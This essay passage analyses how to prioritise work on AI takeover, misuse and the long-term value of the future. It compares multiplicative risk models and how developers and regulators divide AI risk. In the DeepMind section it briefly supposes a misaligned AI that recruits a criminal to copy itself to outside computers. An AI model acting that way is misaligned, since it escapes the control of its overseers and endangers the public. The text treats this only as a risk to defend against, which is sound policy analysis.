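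A forum review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, takes this doubt further. The reviewer finds it plausible that events this century will have permanent effects but sees no evidence that people can predict whether those effects will be good. For example, a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that superintelligent advisers could help write later, and helping democracies might be harmful if it led to a rush to settle space.

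The treaty example is a stronger objection to permanent agreements than to temporary ones. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless governments renew them. It cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements came into force four years after that. Expiry dates can work without anyone knowing which arrangement is best, as long as later governments are free to change the arrangement.

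The reviewer also objects that one essay in the series models the value of the future as a product of factors between 0 and 1, when a future with vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds could be worse than nothing. If F is negative, raising S makes the expected future worse, and measures that only give humanity more power could do harm. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, but they accept that the worlds people save might be bad even if the average future is good.

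With enough factors, the same model can make almost any future look worthless. A hundred factors at 63 per cent each would have a product of about 10⁻²⁰. The reviewer thinks numbers like this could make flourishing astronomically more important than survival. But the calculation treats the factors as independent, a mistake forecasters also make with long chains of steps. A society wise enough to get one factor right would probably get others right too. If a society has even a 1 per cent chance of getting everything right, the average value is at least 1 per cent of the maximum.

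A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that most of the remaining value depends on just two things: whether humanity sets up a thorough process for deciding what to do with its future, and what share of resources people then use as that process recommends. If everything else were worth little, a 50 per cent chance of such a process, with a fifth of resources used as it recommends, would give an F of about 10 per cent. Raising either number would help, and people would not have to settle every moral question first. But designing a process that rival powers would accept may be as hard as settling those questions.

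### When work on one part changes another

All these comparisons assume that people can change one factor at a time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and even a moderate increase can cancel the gain from alignment work. If that work raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers the chance of avoiding misuse from 0.9 to 0.8, the product stays at 0.72. The overall risk has not fallen, but a researcher who measured only takeover would report that the risk had halved.

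The remedy is to estimate how much each *action* would change the overall risk, rather than how important each part is. This means estimating every factor twice, with and without the action, and comparing the products. The table shows this comparison for some invented actions, starting from the same figures as before.

| Action | Avoiding takeover | Avoiding misuse | Value given success | Whole |
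|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.216 |
| Alignment advance with no side effects | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.243 |
| Alignment advance that also helps misuse | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.216 |
| Smaller alignment advance with no side effects | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.232 |
| Better protection against theft of AI models | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.234 |
| All advanced AI under one government | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.171 |

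A specialist in takeover would rank protection against theft last of these five actions because it does the least to prevent takeover, but its overall effect is better than that of the smaller alignment advance. Control by one government is the worst choice because it lowers the value of the future that follows, though it would rank first if only takeover and misuse were considered. The world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* is a bad choice for the same reason.

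Proposals often affect several factors at once. One of Forethought's suggestions is for a single country or coalition to get far enough ahead in AI that it can slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken. This could reduce the risk of takeover and give people more time to decide what they want, but it could also give one group enough power to establish a dictatorship. Forethought therefore prefers versions in which several companies or several democratic countries share the lead. Speeding up AI development in democracies might stop autocracies from dominating, but it could also intensify the race.

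Other proposals could help with more than one factor. Giving AI systems some legal rights might reduce their incentive to take over, and if they can suffer, it would also make the future better. Training AI to have good values could limit the damage if developers lost control of it, and might also improve the advice it gives while people stay in charge. The forum reviewer warns that an AI whose values were slightly wrong could mislead the people who relied on it. MacAskill says that nobody has deeply vetted the ideas on the list, and he expects many to be mistaken or even harmful.

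Estimating the effect on the whole doesn't require a complete model of the world. For the alignment advance in the table, the question is whether a higher risk of misuse would cancel the gain of 12.5 per cent. If the chance of avoiding misuse fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, the total would still rise by 10 per cent, so a rough estimate would be enough to approve the work. Precision matters only when the side effect might be about as large as the benefit, or when two actions score almost the same.

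### Why specialists can still be right

Not everyone has to work on every problem, because people have different skills, and these can matter more than the average importance of each problem. For example, a team of machine learning engineers might be able to raise either the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.2 points or the value of the future by 0.05 points. With the starting figures above, a point on value is worth 2.7 points on takeover, so their work on value would be worth about 0.13 points on takeover. The engineers should therefore stay with alignment, even though value is the weakest factor. A team of constitutional lawyers might reasonably choose to work on value instead.

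MacAskill similarly expects that personal fit will often decide whether someone should choose a career in survival or flourishing, since he thinks the best overall portfolio includes a lot of work on both. Work on flourishing suits people who are comfortable with unsettled questions and can move between philosophy and practical proposals. He thinks many others would do better to join an established field or to build up skills and savings until there is more to do.

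Specialists save everyone else time. An alignment researcher can spend years learning why one training method fails, and would learn much less if they spent half of that time on diplomacy. But specialists may ignore effects outside their own field, or all work on the same few parts, so someone has to check the effects between fields and notice which parts nobody is working on. How companies and governments divide the risk when they assign duties can make this easier or harder.

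### Who works on what

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It focuses on technical work against the first two. For misuse, it proposes identifying dangerous abilities early and keeping people who mean harm from reaching them, through security, limits on access and monitoring. For misalignment, it proposes that developers try to build an aligned model, partly by finding better ways to oversee systems whose work people struggle to judge. They would also monitor the model and restrict what it can access, in case it is misaligned anyway.

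The paper sets aside mistakes because ordinary testing and safety engineering should already prevent most severe ones. It also sets aside structural risks because they require new norms and institutions, which one developer can't create by changing its own models. These limits are sensible for a technical plan, but they leave structural risks to organizations that may have no plan for addressing them.

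DeepMind's division allows for mixed cases, such as a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself to outside computers. DeepMind expects the defences for misuse and misalignment together to handle most of these cases, and leaves defences designed for combinations to later work. Monitoring and limits on access already help against both misuse and misalignment, so a team that judged them only by their effect on misuse would undervalue them.

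Other companies organize much of their safety work around what a model can do. Chin reports that companies' frameworks generally test for particular abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas on which its members agree: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic also compares its models with thresholds, such as the chemical and biological weapons threshold it applied to Mythos 5 in June 2026.

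The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with EU law, lists four systemic risks. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control closely match the industry's list. The fourth risk is harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its 2025 framework and left it to other company policies, so the same danger could require a formal assessment under the EU code but not under OpenAI's framework.

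The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for governments, uses the broader headings of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It reviews evidence and doesn't recommend policies, so listing a risk under a heading doesn't make anyone responsible for it.

| Scheme | Main parts | Treatment of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Recognizes mixed cases, but relies mostly on the defences for each part |
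| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Sets separate thresholds for each ability |
| EU code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Considers whether harm could compound or cascade, but traces it from a single model |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Reviews the evidence mainly topic by topic |

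Separate thresholds can miss a danger that requires two abilities. Suppose an attacker must steal a restricted design from a laboratory's computers and then build what it describes, with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each step. A new model raises both chances to 30 per cent. Each test would show a threefold improvement, which might fall below the company's threshold. But the chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 1 to 9 per cent, a ninefold increase. Developers could detect this by testing the full attack, without inventing a new category of risk.

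That test would still miss some dangers. Chin adds gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk to the three areas that companies usually test. Examining a single model before release can't show whether people will slowly lose influence over the economy, whether two governments will frighten each other into war, or how the model will interact with systems that other companies have yet to build. Governments are responsible for preventing wars, but they may not have given any official the job of asking how a new model changes the chance of one.

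It is least clear who should be responsible for how power is used after AI. None of these schemes makes this a main part, although on MacAskill's figures most of the value lies there. Some groups are well placed to handle parts of it. Legislatures can limit what officials may do with AI, treaty negotiators can delay claims to resources in space, and a company can decide what its models should do if an executive asks for help in seizing power.

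Someone also needs to be responsible for the links between the parts. A developer could require each safety team to estimate how its main proposals would affect the risks that other teams handle, and give one person the authority to reject a proposal that shifts risk from one team's area to another's. This would catch an alignment method that makes a model easier to misuse, but not a policy that makes the company safer by pushing its rivals to take more risks. To catch such a policy, a regulator would need the same estimates from several developers, along with their plans for what to do if a competitor pulls ahead.
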